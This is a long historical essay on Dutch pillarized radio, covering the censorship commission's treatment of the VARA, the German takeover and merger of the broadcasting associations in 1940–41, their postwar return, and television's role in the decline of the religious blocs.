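The communists fared worst. In 1929 they and the small Revolutionary Socialist Party had each received a few election slots, on condition that an intelligence officer attended every meeting about the broadcasts. The post office's papers list no communist body among the small licence holders of the 1930s. When the election exceptions ended after 1933, the communists probably lost the only means of broadcasting they had used.

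The Dutch national socialists, the NSB, had applied for airtime of their own but had none either. De Kock writes that the censors still protected them under the ban on insulting people of other convictions, but saw no problem in the NCRV's regular attacks on communists.

In 1935 the NSB sought seats for its supporters on the boards of the AVRO's local branches to influence the programmes. Wijfjes, in *Willem Vogt, de AVRO en de Duitse bezetting* (2025), describes how Vogt, the AVRO's director, opposed this in the association's programme guide. The attempt failed, and the AVRO quickly changed its statutes to prevent another one.

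The AVRO was slower to act against individuals. L.C.W. Ekering, a Protestant minister, had presented some of its morning devotions since 1928 and joined the NSB in 1936. The AVRO kept him because he left politics out of his broadcasts and because it considered itself neutral. Members began asking for his dismissal in December 1938. In June 1939 he won a seat on the Amsterdam city council for the NSB, which had campaigned on antisemitism. The AVRO dismissed him on 1 September. It publicly denied that the reason was political.

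### How much of the airtime was political

Most of what the associations broadcast was music. Terra Media's *Radio Netherlands* (2010) reproduces official figures for 1937.

| Association | Serious music | Light music | Spoken word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVRO | 18% | 57% | 25% |
| KRO | 18% | 52% | 30% |
| NCRV | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| VARA | 9% | 65% | 26% |

If the four broadcasters had equal airtime, spoken word took up about 30% of their hours. Politics was only part of that, since spoken word also included religious services, sport, plays, and programmes for women, young people and the sick, as well as talks on economic, social and foreign affairs.

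The VARA broadcast the most light music of the four, and only the AVRO had less spoken word. The VARA had 20% of all airtime, so its spoken programmes took up about 5% of the total, or roughly three-quarters of one broadcasting day a week on one transmitter. Even if half of these programmes had been political, the VARA, the country's main opposition broadcaster, would have used less than 3% of Dutch airtime for politics.

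By 1937 the commission had been at work for seven years, and the VARA might have broadcast more talks without it. The share of spoken word on the VARA rose from 26% in 1937 to 37% in 1952. But the KRO's share also rose by eleven percentage points, from 30% to 41%, and the commission had much less trouble with the KRO. The censorship may have changed the tone of the VARA's talks more than their number.

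### One pillar under control, or a limit on control?

De Kock reports that more than 80% of the commission's interventions concerned the VARA. The other three large associations each had as much airtime as the VARA but together accounted for less than 20%. Per hour of airtime, the commission therefore intervened against the VARA at least twelve times as often as against the other three on average.

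This alone does not prove bias, because the VARA was also the association most willing to provoke. Even a commission with socialist members might have intervened against it more often. But the commission let the NCRV attack communists, and before 1930 all four large associations had alarmed ministers with remarks about foreign countries. Given this record, Reymer's promise of objectivity looks weak. DBNL also warns against judging the labour movement by the censors' files, since what Wijfjes calls its militant culture may be mostly what the censors disliked.

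The other reading is that having several licence holders made full control harder than it would have been with a state broadcaster. The commission could forbid a programme, but it could not make one or choose an association's director. The VARA kept its 20% of airtime throughout the decade, though the commission treated it as the main source of trouble. With a single state broadcaster, the same religious politicians could have kept socialists off the air altogether by not inviting them. The NSB's failure at the AVRO also supports this reading, since even complete success would have given it only one of the four associations.

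People whom one organization rejected could also turn to another. In November 1939 the AVRO dismissed its reporter Gustav Czopp, who had published a scathing book about Dutch radio. Vogt could not stop the adult-education broadcaster from booking Czopp for a lecture, but in February 1940 the AVRO refused to print his name beside it in its programme guide.

The freethinkers had discovered the limit of this protection in 1929, when a single official at the transmitter silenced them even though two associations were willing to give them airtime. From 1935 one company, Nozema, in which the associations worked together with the state post and telephone service, managed all the transmitters, so whoever controlled it could take every association off the air at once.

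## The German takeover of 1940–1941 and the return of the associations

German soldiers reached the AVRO studio in Hilversum on 15 May 1940, five days after the invasion began. By that evening a single German office controlled what Dutch transmitters broadcast. The associations kept their boards, members and programme guides. They continued broadcasting under their own names until early 1941, when the occupier replaced them with one state broadcaster.

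Much of the evidence comes from Wijfjes, whom the town of Hilversum commissioned to examine Willem Vogt's conduct during the occupation. He relies heavily on files from the post-war purges and from a criminal investigation into Vogt, and he warns that both accusers and accused filled them with gossip and score-settling. The AVRO's board minutes from 1940 have not survived.

### One company for all the transmitters

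Nozema, the associations' joint company with the state post and telephone service (PTT), had run all the transmitters since 1935. Melching writes that Nozema's founding ended private ownership of the transmitters. Its director was Dubois, formerly of the NSF factory, and its board chairman was Pieter Gerbrandy, later prime minister of the Dutch government in London.

In May 1940 Dutch army engineers blew up the Hilversum transmitter to keep it from the Germans, and the emergency studio in The Hague was not ready for use. Nozema had only one transmitter still available, which halved the associations' airtime.

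The Germans took control of broadcasting by stationing people at the studio and deciding what the remaining transmitter could carry. They did not need to buy Nozema or replace its director, Dubois, who was still in charge when it later became part of the PTT. Practical control changed hands within a day, and the formal arrangements followed much later.

### The first orders

Ernst Freudenberg, who had worked in German radio since 1933 and had been preparing the takeover since March, arrived on 15 May. His unit brought two weeks' worth of gramophone records of Dutch broadcasts in case the associations could not or would not make programmes. He started with the AVRO because it had the largest following and the most modern studio.

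The NSB, the Dutch national socialist party, expected to benefit at once. Its leader, Anton Mussert, telephoned that morning to demand airtime, and the AVRO's programme director refused after consulting Vogt, who was away in Haarlem. In the afternoon an NSB member of parliament came to the door, and Vogt and the mayor of Hilversum turned him away. Freudenberg did not object, because he did not want the first voice on the air after days of silence to belong to a party that most Dutch people hated.

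The AVRO was broadcasting again that evening. The German terms looked mild. The associations could air anything that did not oppose Germany, Hitler or the German army, and could even close the day with the national anthem. A German supervision office, the Rundfunkbetreuungsstelle (RBS), would check every programme. On 17 May Freudenberg told all the associations' leaders that national socialism was not for export and that none of them would have to broadcast anything against its own identity.

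Wijfjes describes general relief. The associations had submitted their texts to a Dutch commission for ten years, so another censor did not seem a big change. Getting every association used to asking permission was probably the clearest way the pre-war censorship helped the occupier.

The radio news also came from a single source, the national news agency ANP. A German embassy official had taken control of the agency directly after the Dutch army surrendered, and on 16 May he ordered the dismissal of all 23 of its Jewish staff and four more at an affiliated agency. An NSB supporter soon became editor-in-chief, and from then on the bulletins carried only news that the Germans had approved. The associations had no news service of comparable reach to replace the ANP.

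### What each association did

The associations had lost half their airtime and feared that members would stop paying. They responded separately. Wijfjes has reconstructed their first measures and reported what he could find about their Jewish staff.

| Association | Measures in May 1940 | Jewish staff |
|---|---|---|
| NCRV | Waited, trusting its members to stay | One organist, who went on playing under a stage name |
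| KRO | Dismissed everyone, including the board, with three months' pay | Most Jewish musicians had already gone between 1933 and 1939, as board members pressed for a purely Catholic broadcaster |
| VARA | Cut wages by 10% for the lowest paid and up to 50% for the highest | About fourteen, most of them behind the scenes |
| AVRO | Ended seventeen freelance contracts | 22 people, seven of whom lost freelance contracts |

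The AVRO's decision of 21 May has caused the longest argument about wartime Dutch radio. The seven included the football commentator Han Hollander, the children's choir leader Jacob Hamel and the conductor Albert van Raalte, who heard the news on his fiftieth birthday. In 1972 the historian Loe de Jong wrote that Vogt had dismissed all nine of the AVRO's Jewish staff, which he corrected in a single sentence in 1988. The journalist Dick Verkijk, who wrote the standard book on radio under the occupation, listed the episode under "antisemitic measures" in 1974, and most later writers followed him.

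Vogt said after the war that he had to cut freelancers to protect some 220 permanent staff, and that he wanted to get the best-known Jewish voices "out of the danger zone" because the Nazi press was calling the AVRO a Jewish stronghold. Wijfjes finds no evidence of an antisemitic motive. Ten of the seventeen were not Jewish, two of those ten had asked to leave because they would not work under German supervision, and at least ten Jewish employees kept their permanent posts. Van Raalte testified that he felt Vogt had dropped him because he was Jewish, but by then he was in a bitter dispute with the AVRO and had earlier signed a statement thanking it.

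It is uncertain whether the Germans had asked for the dismissals. Freudenberg told investigators that he had ordered them in writing. His deputy, Eberhard Taubert, denied that any written order existed, and the VARA's very detailed notes of the meetings at the time contain no mention of one. Between 17 and 20 May, however, the RBS had told the boards to follow German cultural guidelines, which excluded Jewish contributors from programmes.

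The later careers of the seventeen help test Vogt's first reason, the shortage of airtime. The second transmitter returned to service in the summer, and by the end of July at least five of the eight non-Jewish freelancers whom the AVRO had dropped were back on its programmes. Of the seven Jewish freelancers, the singer Jetty Cantor performed anonymously with an ensemble until November, and the violinist Nicolas Roth played once in August. The shortage can explain why the AVRO cut contracts in May, but not this difference. Fear for the people concerned, fear for the AVRO or obedience to the guidelines would each explain it. Whatever the reason, the best-known Jewish names disappeared from the country's largest broadcaster within two weeks of the occupation, perhaps without the occupier needing to put anything in writing.

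The money argument is also weak because the sums were small relative to the AVRO's capital of about 2.5 million guilders. Hamel probably earned 212.50 guilders a month there, and a year's pay at that rate for all fifteen people the AVRO dropped would have cost some 38,000 guilders, or 1.5% of its capital. Wijfjes himself calls the treatment of the freelancers, Jewish and non-Jewish, harsh. The Germans murdered Hamel and Hollander at Sobibor in July 1943.

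### From five associations to one

In the summer of 1940 the German occupiers still kept politics off the air, which shut out the NSB too. On 22 June the party founded a "National Broadcaster", led by L.C.W. Ekering, the minister whom the AVRO had dismissed the year before, and a former deputy head of the AVRO's administration. According to van der Logt's *Het theater van de nieuwe orde* (2008), Freudenberg and Taubert refused to let it broadcast.

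On 24 October 1940, Berlin decided to replace the associations with a single body modelled on the German state broadcaster, the Reichs-Rundfunk-Gesellschaft (RRG). A month later the occupier set up a Department of Public Information and Arts to oversee radio and the rest of cultural life. On 28 November its head, Goedewaagen, told the chairmen of the associations that an NSB engineer would lead the Radio Council and that Dubois would act as "delegate for the concentration of the broadcasting associations". The public learned of this on 12 December.

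Propaganda had meanwhile begun to reach listeners through the associations themselves. On the day of the announcement, the AVRO broadcast the first of a series of radio plays that glorified blood and soil. The national socialist journalist Max Blokzijl began his regular talks on 2 February 1941, and on Sunday 16 February nine programmes were propagandist. Van der Logt considers the new broadcaster, the Nederlandsche Omroep (in full, Rijksradio De Nederlandsche Omroep), fully nazified by 9 March.

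The men who carried out the merger were not national socialists, and they had a reputation as opponents of the movement. Dubois came from Nozema, his assistant A.A.M. Enserinck had been secretary of the Radio Council since 1938, and J.F. Haccoû was the accountant who managed the transfer. But Dubois and Enserinck had long disliked the way the associations pursued their own interests, and both had argued on Nozema's board for a national broadcaster, often with Gerbrandy's support. Dubois and Enserinck had learned how the whole system worked through the joint bodies, and they thought it wasteful. They therefore had the knowledge needed for the merger the occupier wanted, and some sympathy with its aim.

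Vogt had also sought a national broadcaster since the 1920s, and in late 1940 he tried to become head of this one. Verkijk treats the attempt as proof that Vogt was on the wrong side. When Dutch investigators questioned Freudenberg in 1947, he remembered Vogt as a reserved man who cooperated only when told to, and said he had favoured him for his experience, not his politics. Freudenberg, a former German propaganda officer, had little reason to protect Vogt by then, although he may have wanted to make his own choices look harmless.

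Dubois was supposed to run the new organization. He demanded that it make no propaganda for national socialism or against the royal family or the Jews, and that it respect freedom of religion. The Germans refused, and the NSB member W.A. Herweijer took over on 1 May 1941. Van der Logt says that Dubois resigned because he realized the broadcaster was a puppet. Wijfjes adds that Dubois went on winding up the associations until January 1944, while running Nozema and later handling the radio tax. His double salary made him one of the best-paid officials in the occupied Netherlands.

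### The staff and the radio tax

Around nine in ten of the associations' roughly one thousand employees moved to the state broadcaster. The associations mostly left the choice to each employee. Only the KRO's board, on the archbishop's advice, urged its reporters and announcers not to go, and Wijfjes knows of nobody who complied.

Working conditions probably mattered. The new organization offered pensions, sickness insurance and better protection for freelancers. People who refused on grounds of conscience also received generous terms, starting with full pay for some months. Those with more than five years' service then received 70% of their pay for four or five years, 60% for another five, and 50% for life. About a hundred people applied for these terms.

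Jewish staff had no choice, because every employee of the state broadcaster had to declare "Aryan" descent. Fifteen Jewish musicians stayed for a while because the new organization had taken over the orchestras intact and their conductors resisted losing them, but all fifteen had lost their posts by 1 July 1941. The German supervisors allowed Jewish staff the same compensation as conscientious objectors, although that spring the Department forbade the use of public money for Jewish musicians dismissed from other orchestras.

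Part of the money came from a tax on radio listeners, which the occupier introduced on 1 January 1941. Before the war the associations and the government had argued over how to levy such a tax and divide the proceeds, and in 1940 they had still not agreed. The occupier could impose the tax without their agreement, and it needed a new source of income because dissolving the associations meant losing their members' contributions and the profits from their guides. The associations' confiscated assets paid for the compensation scheme for seven months, and after that the tax did.

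The tax on radio sets remained after the occupation, and the Netherlands kept a licence fee until 2000. Everyone with a set now paid, whichever broadcaster they preferred. An association funded by its members loses that money only if it loses members, but when the state collects the money, a minister can also withhold it.

### Why the associations lasted ten months

The associations shared transmitters and a news supplier, and a censor had checked their texts for a decade. The German occupier took over the transmitters and the news supplier within days, and replaced the censor. It did not need the agreement of the associations' separate boards for any of this, and having more associations would not have changed the outcome.

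The associations kept broadcasting for ten months under the occupation, but nothing in the record suggests that they forced this delay, through their division or otherwise. Freudenberg wanted the Dutch to choose national socialism freely, and familiar programmes under familiar names suited that aim better than a German station would have. The occupier ended the arrangement when it judged that this policy had run its course, so the delay reflects German policy more than the associations' strength.

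The associations also did not use their independence to act together. In May 1940 each made its own plans for its staff, and in 1941 each left the decision to individuals. A joint refusal to broadcast would have been a considerable nuisance to Freudenberg, who had enough records for two weeks. But it would also have put the associations' leaders and staff in serious danger, and it would not have kept the Germans from the transmitter.

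### What listeners had left

After the spring of 1941, the state broadcaster ran all the domestic stations. It broadcast mostly music and entertainment, so speeches did not drive listeners away. In 1941–1943, light music, cabaret and variety filled 45% of its hours, serious music 28%, the spoken word 18%, and news and commentary 9%. Van der Logt thinks it copied this approach from the associations, which had used entertainment to convey their own message in the 1930s.

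The other choice was to listen to foreign stations. From July 1940 the Dutch government in London broadcast a short daily programme, Radio Oranje, over the BBC. The occupier banned such listening that same month, but it could not easily check what people listened to at home. In July 1940 German troops also had the local police collect the radios of Jewish residents in Alkmaar, and on 11 May 1943 the occupier declared all Dutch radio sets confiscated.

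Control of the transmitters let the Germans decide everything broadcast from Hilversum, but people could still hear London on their radio sets, and the only way to stop that was to confiscate the sets. By doing so, the Germans lost most of the audience for their own broadcaster. They had already concluded that the Dutch stations had little propaganda value. From 1 June 1943 the RRG ran the second Hilversum station directly, and the programme guide stopped appearing a month later.

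The Dutch government in exile dismissed the entire staff of the state broadcaster on 17 September 1944, according to the Nationaal Archief. The Germans took over what was left of Dutch radio. On 5 May 1945 the staff of the old associations lost their posts too, which left the government free, at least formally, to set up a new broadcasting system.

### The plan for one national broadcaster

During the occupation, representatives of the AVRO, KRO, NCRV and VARA met with a government delegate to plan the rebuilding of radio. Vogt later published a white paper on these talks. By 1944 he was confident enough to offer Van Raalte, the conductor he had dropped in 1940, the leadership of a future radio orchestra.

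The other group wanted a single national broadcaster without associations. It included programme makers such as Frits Thors, an AVRO announcer before the war who later introduced the programmes of Herrijzend Nederland ("the Netherlands rising again"), the liberated country's station. The former resistance press supported the group. It could also hope that G. van der Leeuw, the education minister of 1945–1946, would listen, since he had criticized the country's division into blocs in 1930.

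Both groups fought partly through the purges. Wijfjes describes how supporters of a national broadcaster used the events of 21 May 1940 against Vogt. One commission judged him unfit for any leading post in radio, but after he appealed, a second considered a reprimand sufficient. In August 1946 his opponents in the broadcasting dispute prompted a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped in March 1948. Vogt maintained that the whole affair was a plot by people who wanted to abolish the associations. He exaggerated, since the contracts of 1940 raised real questions, but the timing of the accusations closely matches the dispute over radio.

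The AVRO had campaigned for a national broadcaster before the war, but it opposed one after 1945. The postwar broadcaster would have been a new organization, probably without Vogt, and he defended the associations alongside the rivals he had once called sectarian.

### Why the plan failed

Melching writes that the occupation had compromised the idea of a national broadcaster and that its supporters gave up only in 1947. This explanation is plausible, because the only national broadcaster Dutch listeners had known was the one the Germans created, and some officials who had favoured the idea before the war had helped to build it. But the war had also compromised the associations, as their opponents often said, so something else must have decided the matter in the associations' favour.

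The associations could call on their followers again. The AVRO had 207,000 members at the start of 1940. Together the associations had held a monopoly on detailed programme listings, which made their weekly guides very profitable. The occupier had seized studios and bank balances but had not been able to dissolve the Catholic Church or the Protestant churches, through which the KRO and the NCRV could reach most of the people they had lost.

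Support from political parties probably mattered most to the associations' return. The Catholic party won the first post-war election, in May 1946, and formed a government with Labour, the successor to the VARA's old party. This gave two of the four large associations allies in the cabinet. The AVRO had no such party or church behind it, but it had been one of the four partners in the wartime preparations and could return on the same terms as the others.

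The compromise was the Nederlandse Radio Unie (NRU, Dutch Radio Union), which began work in 1947 as the umbrella body for radio. It provided shared services and operational support, while each association filled its own hours under its own name. The airtime shares of 1930 did not change. The NRU resembled the state commission's 1926 plan in its facilities but not in its programmes. Some people had wanted radio to have a common voice, but the associations that owned the NRU had little interest in giving it one.

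### An invader and a domestic government

The German takeover is weak evidence against Dommering's claim that no government can capture a pillarized broadcasting system by replacing the managers of one organization. The Germans instead relied on military occupation, which would have given them control of a national broadcaster like the BBC at least as quickly.

Much of the German dismantling of the associations was ordinary administration. The Germans replaced the head of the Radio Council, appointed an official to merge the associations, levied a tax and relied on the state's existing role in running the transmitters. A Dutch government with a majority in parliament could have done most of this by law. The associations' separate boards protected their appointments and opinions, but the state could always interfere with their licences and the company that put them on the air.

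A domestic government trying to take over broadcasting would have met political resistance that the Germans did not. In 1930 the AVRO filled a sports ground in The Hague with protesters, and the religious associations had allies in every cabinet of the period. By the summer of 1940 the cabinet was in London, parliament no longer met, and the Germans controlled the press. The associations had lost their political protection before the Germans interfered with them, so the case cannot show how long they would have held out with that protection.

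The best evidence about capture from within comes from the NSB. It failed to win seats on the AVRO's local boards in 1935, to get on the air on 15 May 1940, and to succeed with its own broadcaster that June. It obtained the leading posts only when the Germans handed them over. This record supports divided control, but the NSB was a small party, with about 8% of the vote at its peak in 1935. It never held a ministry, so it could not try the administrative route that the occupier used.

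Control of the transmitters would have mattered to any such government, much as control of a few large data centres might matter for AI. The Dutch kept that part of the system after the war. The associations went back to sharing Nozema's transmitters, and Vogt resumed his seat on its board.

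## Television and the decline of the pillars after 1951

After the war, the associations returned with their 1930 airtime shares, and for about fifteen years the blocs behind them seemed as solid as ever. Eurozine describes the pillars of that period as more closed than before the occupation. Much of this structure broke down between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. The dates and the surveys support only part of the common explanation, which is television. It started in 1951 with a single channel that all the associations had to share.

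### Votes and churchgoing

Election results give the clearest picture of when the blocs weakened. The three main religious parties, the Catholic People's Party (KVP) and the Protestant ARP and Christian Historical Union (CHU), together won about half the vote at every election from 1946 to 1963. The table compares their share with the spread of television sets. The television figures come from the historian Jan Bank's *Televisie in de jaren zestig*.

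| Election | Combined vote of KVP, ARP and CHU | Households with a television set |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 50% | under 1% (1956) |
| 1959 | 49% | 20% (1960) |
| 1963 | 49% | over 50% (January 1964) |
| 1967 | 45% | almost 80% (early 1968) |

By 1972 the three parties had 31% of the vote. The Catholic KVP fell from 31.9% in 1963 to 17.7% in 1972, which accounts for about four-fifths of the combined decline. The CHU also lost heavily, but the orthodox Protestant ARP barely changed, going from 8.7% to 8.8%.

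Catholic churchgoing fell at about the same time. Nearly two-thirds of Dutch Catholics went to Sunday Mass in 1966, and fewer than half did in 1970.

### What people listened to

Loyalty to the associations is harder to measure, because the first published listening surveys date only from the early 1950s. The government commissioned one of them from the national statistics office (CBS) to help predict what television would do to Dutch culture. The CBS found that people listened to the radio for an average of fourteen hours a week, so much that the researchers suspected most of it was background noise. In the evenings families chose their programmes together. They liked variety shows, radio plays and quizzes, and relatively few listened to religious broadcasts.

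The sociologist Klaas van Dijk reached similar conclusions after questioning secondary school pupils in the north of the country. He called the living-room radio an "acoustic ornament". One CBS interviewer, after talking to a group of workers, remarked that the radio did little for their religious or political education.

Bank concludes that this research contains no evidence that listeners usually tuned in only to their own broadcaster, but he gives no figures for how many Catholics listened to the VARA or how many socialists to the KRO. The surveys show that the associations' religious and political programmes, the reason for having separate associations, attracted the smallest audiences. Listening to another pillar's broadcaster may also have meant little, since a Catholic family could enjoy the VARA's dance music without sitting through its talks.

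### The bishops' letter of 1954

The Catholic bishops considered such listening harmful. On Sunday 30 May 1954, churches all over the country sold a 48-page booklet at their doors for 25 cents, in which the bishops instructed Catholics how to behave in public life. According to Nissen's *Humanisme van het Kruis* (2005), the bishops forbade Catholics to join the VARA, the socialist union federation NVV, the Humanist League or the League for Sexual Reform. They also forbade Catholics to read the socialist press or listen to the VARA regularly. They strongly advised against joining the Labour Party but did not forbid it. Catholics who defied the prohibitions risked being denied the sacraments.

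The bishops were trying to stop a decline that had already started. *De Nederlandse Bisschoppen in Beraad (1951-1953)* (1995) traces the letter to their worries in the early 1950s that Catholic unity was weakening. In the 1952 election Labour overtook the KVP, and a conservative Catholic splinter party won two seats. The Catholic workers' movement also threatened to found its own party.

The letter divided Catholics. *Mandement en gewetensvraag* (1954), an article in the Catholic journal *Streven*, bases the bishops' authority on their succession from the apostles. But the organized Catholics in the Labour Party stayed in the party. Willems (1955) told its congress that they had asked themselves whether their position had become un-Catholic and decided that it had not. The NVV broke off its cooperation with the Catholic unions, and the letter dominated parliament's general debates of 1954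 and 1955.

The splinter party did rejoin the KVP, but the election results suggest that the letter had little other effect on the vote. In 1952 the KVP won 28.7% and the splinter party 2.7%, a total of 31.4%, and in 1956 the reunited KVP won 31.7%. The bishops withdrew the prohibitions in the mid-1960s.

The bishops probably assumed that many Catholics heard the VARA now and then, since they forbade only *regular* listening. Nobody could check what a family listened to at home, so the bishops had to rely on conscience. Bank also finds their worry hard to justify, since the associations had promised the government after the war not to broadcast anything that undermined religion, morality or authority, and the VARA kept this promise like the others.

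### How television started

The associations wanted to keep control of television but were reluctant to start it. Jan van der Heijden describes this reluctance in the yearbook of the Katholiek Documentatie Centrum (1996), a Catholic archive in Nijmegen. Philips said it had invested fifty million guilders in television between 1945 and 1950, and it wanted a market at home. According to Piët, it warned the cabinet that without television it would collapse within ten years. The government thought television too expensive while the country was still rebuilding. Most of the associations did not want to pay for it either, and doubted that the programmes would be any good. They agreed to take part mainly because they feared the AVRO would otherwise start television alone.

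The associations therefore set up a joint foundation, the Nederlandse Televisie Stichting (NTS), which held the licence. Each evening's television had a general part and a part by one association, and the associations took turns. They paid for and made the programmes, Philips supplied the equipment, and the state post and telephone service built the transmitter. In 1951 there were three hours of television a week. So when the bishops told Catholics in 1954 to avoid the VARA, the Catholic KRO had been sharing a channel with it for almost three years.

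The first Dutch television broadcast, on 2 October 1951, opened with a speech by Cals, the Catholic state secretary for education and culture. Righart (1995), in *De eindeloze jaren zestig*, comments on the speech's grim tone. Cals warned that mass recreation threatened the human personality, as mass labour had before it. He would have preferred a national programme that no single broadcasting association could block, but the Television Decree of 1956 provided for a joint programme over which each association kept a veto.

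Pope Pius XII was more hopeful about television, which he saw as a way to spread the gospel and bring church services to people who could not leave home. He also feared that it would bring the bad influence of the cinema into the family. Orthodox Protestants had stronger religious objections, which may have delayed television's arrival in some of their homes. That delay is one possible reason the ARP's vote held up better than the KVP's.

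### One channel for everyone

The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The Netherlands* gives the usual explanation, that television at first confirmed the pillars but then helped to undo them because everybody watched everything that was on, whichever association had made it. Radio listeners could choose between two Dutch stations, but until the second television channel opened in 1964, viewers could only watch the association whose turn it was or switch off. Piët thinks this exposure to the other pillars, which she calls smelling one another's nests, made their members restless.

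The facts behind this argument are mostly sound. In a survey published in 1965, researchers estimated that 87% of the television audience watched on an average weekday evening. In November 1962, 85% of Dutch households watched or listened to at least part of the AVRO's 23-hour charity appeal for a village for disabled people. But "everything" is an exaggeration. In the 1965 survey, only 32% of set owners watched every programme when they sat down to watch, so most were still selective.

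Bank rejects this conclusion, arguing that if radio listeners had never kept to their own association, television's single channel cannot have been what first showed people other views. The single-channel explanation also fits the dates poorly. Only a fifth of households had a television in 1960, and a little over half had one at the start of 1964, the year the second channel opened. More than a third of the households with television in early 1968 had bought their first set after January 1964, so they had known a single channel for a few months at most. Most of the religious parties' losses came after the second channel opened, when viewers had a choice again.

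Dutch-speaking viewers in Belgium had only one domestic channel until 1977, but the Belgian pillars generally lasted longer than the Dutch ones, so a single channel was evidently not enough by itself to dissolve a pillar.

The content of the programmes probably mattered more than the number of channels. *Een stille revolutie?*, a book on Dutch culture in the 1950s, describes television in that decade as improvised and short of money. Until the early 1960s the associations mainly offered plays, games and cabaret. Around 1962 they began to make serious current affairs programmes. In the 1965 survey viewers rated the VARA's *Achter het Nieuws* highest of these, followed by the KRO's *Brandpunt*. The VARA's own following was much smaller than the country, so many of the people who thought well of its programme probably came from other blocs. Unlike dance music, these programmes dealt with politics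 and morals.

The reaction to the VARA's satirical programme *Zo is het toevallig ook nog eens een keer* is more direct evidence of cross-viewing. On 4 January 1964 the programme mocked television addiction in biblical language, which led to weeks of public argument. The researchers Daudt and Sijes analysed the letters that followed and found that most of the hostile ones came from people who were sincerely upset. According to the sociologist Paul Kapteyn, the offended viewers were mainly Protestants and Catholics. Some had probably tuned in because the press had told them to expect a scandal, but they had still watched a socialist programme. Bishop Bekkers of Den Bosch was among those who defended its makers, less than ten years after the bishops had forbidden Catholics to listen regularly to the VARA.

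Television also showed people quarrels inside their own pillar. In October 1966 the KVP's parliamentary leader, Schmelzer, brought down the cabinet of Cals, a member of his own party. The KRO's programme *Brandpunt* then put Schmelzer in a debate with the chairman of the Catholic union federation, and later broadcasts continued to question Catholics about the split. Members of the KVP's party council criticized the programme, and Catholic employers and farmers on the KRO's board called the KRO's chairman to account. Election research found that the affair still troubled former KVP voters in 1967. A second channel would not have prevented this damage, because it came from the Catholic broadcaster itself.

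### Religion, income and leadership

Other explanations place the cause outside television. The sociologist Thurlings argued in 1971 that the Catholic pillar was tottering because the Catholic Church was. As *Een stille revolutie?* summarizes his case, theologians had come to put people's happiness on earth first, so pastoral care gained ground over rules in the Church, and rival wings formed among the faithful. On this account, the crisis in the Church came before the crisis in the parties and associations.

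This fits the election results well, since Catholics accounted for most of the loss. It fits the churchgoing figures less well. Nearly two-thirds of Catholics still attended Mass in 1966, a few months before the election in which the KVP lost more than five percentage points, so many of the voters it lost must still have been going to church. Secularization in the narrow sense of people giving up religion therefore cannot explain the first large drop, but a change in what Catholics thought their religion required of them could.

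Rising incomes and the welfare state may also explain the pillars' decline. A pillar had looked after its people through its unions, insurance funds and charities, which gave them practical reasons to stay. From 1957 the state paid everyone an old-age pension, and from 1965 the Assistance Act gave poor people a right to support, which they had previously sought first from churches and private charities. However, state subsidies kept many of the pillars' own hospitals and schools going. The welfare state doesn't easily explain why the ARP's share of the vote held steady while the KVP's fell, since both parties' voters received the same pensions. Rising incomes let more households buy televisions, so the effects of prosperity and television are hard to separate.

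It also paid for more education. Bank borrows the sociologist J.E. Ellemers's idea of a "secondary elite", young people from the expanding universities and professional schools who worked in the lower and middle ranks of the media, the ministries and the universities. Those in broadcasting worked for rival associations but found they agreed with one another more than with their own boards. One-fifth of the 47 founders of Democrats 66, a new party that opposed the old divisions, worked in the mass media.

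Some leaders loosened their control themselves. On 21 March 1963 Bishop Bekkers said on *Brandpunt* that married couples should decide the size of their family by love and their own conscience, and he did not condemn contraception. He had not sought the other bishops' agreement first. Bank believes this speech made contraception acceptable to many devout Catholics. His evidence is that when the Pope ruled against the pill in 1968, large numbers of Dutch Catholics said they would not follow him. KVP members of parliament also accepted a bill to legalize the sale of contraceptives, on the grounds of personal conscience.

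These events show that opinion changed, but not how much of the change came from one speech. The pill had become available at about the same time, and Bekkers spoke partly because many Catholics already found the old rule impossible to live by. But he did make disobedience less risky, since a Catholic who followed advice a bishop had given on television could hardly expect to lose the sacraments for it. This probably helps to explain why the decline went so fast once it began, because the leaders of a pillar could no longer threaten people with a rule that other leaders of the same pillar had publicly relaxed.

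### Were there ever pillars?

The historian Peter van Dam doubts that the pillars collapsed. In *Staat van verzuiling* (2011), whose subtitle calls pillarization a Dutch myth, he argues that the image of separate columns under one roof misrepresents how people lived. Dutch citizens always dealt with people from other groups, and similar networks of religious and socialist organizations existed in other countries. He instead describes a shift from "heavy" communities, which made demands on many parts of a member's life, to "light" ones that people join and leave more easily.

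The radio surveys support Van Dam. If listeners in the early 1950s chose programmes because they were entertaining, they were already ignoring at home the boundaries that the organizations formally maintained. The liberals, who never quite formed a bloc, fit his view too. But the metaphor did describe something real. In 1954 the bishops could threaten Catholics with religious penalties for joining the wrong union, and by 1965 they no longer wished to. Three parties that had won half the vote for nearly two decades lost over a third of that share in nine years. These facts are consistent with Van Dam's idea of heavier and lighter communities, but not with the stronger claim that the pillars were only a figure of speech.

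### Broadcasting as a strategy

Most of these explanations treat the associations as reflections of groups that already existed. Melching thinks the associations also shaped the groups. He describes the Pacification of 1917 as a political strategy in which Catholics and orthodox Protestants worked together, occasionally making a pact with the socialists, to sideline the liberal elite. It succeeded so well that it became a habit, and the religious parties applied it to each new field, including radio.

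Melching argues that the division of airtime helped to create the blocs it was supposed to represent. His best example is the VARA, which gave up the idea of a national broadcaster once it saw what the religious associations had gained. He calls this "pillar behaviour", a term he borrows from the writer Jan Blokker. The state then protected the arrangement from competition, since no new association could obtain the same status. In the 1950s the associations also delayed the large-scale introduction of television until they could provide the programmes themselves.

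Melching has good evidence for the 1920s, when the outcome was still open and the groups bargained hard. He has less evidence that airtime made people loyal, and the listening surveys cast some doubt on it. The associations may have been better at keeping rivals off the air than at persuading their own listeners. His account of the decline fits this. After the war, he writes, pillarization turned from a way of fighting for a group's interests into a ritual. The organizations had won what they wanted, and their followers had less and less reason to care about them. He therefore dates the start of the decline to the pillars' high point in the 1950s, before most people had a television.

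On this evidence, television accelerated the decline of the pillars more than it caused it. Catholic unity was already weakening by 1952, when there were almost no television sets in the country, and the bishops' attempt to restore it failed. Television then spread the arguments of a new generation of programme makers to most of the country within a few years, under the names of the old broadcasting associations.

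### The associations without their pillars

The blocs' parties and unions had to adapt when their followers left. The KVP, the ARP and the CHU ran a joint list in the 1977 election and later merged into a single party, the Christian Democratic Appeal. In 1976 the Catholic union federation began working with the socialist NVV, which the bishops had forbidden Catholics to join, and the two merged in 1982.

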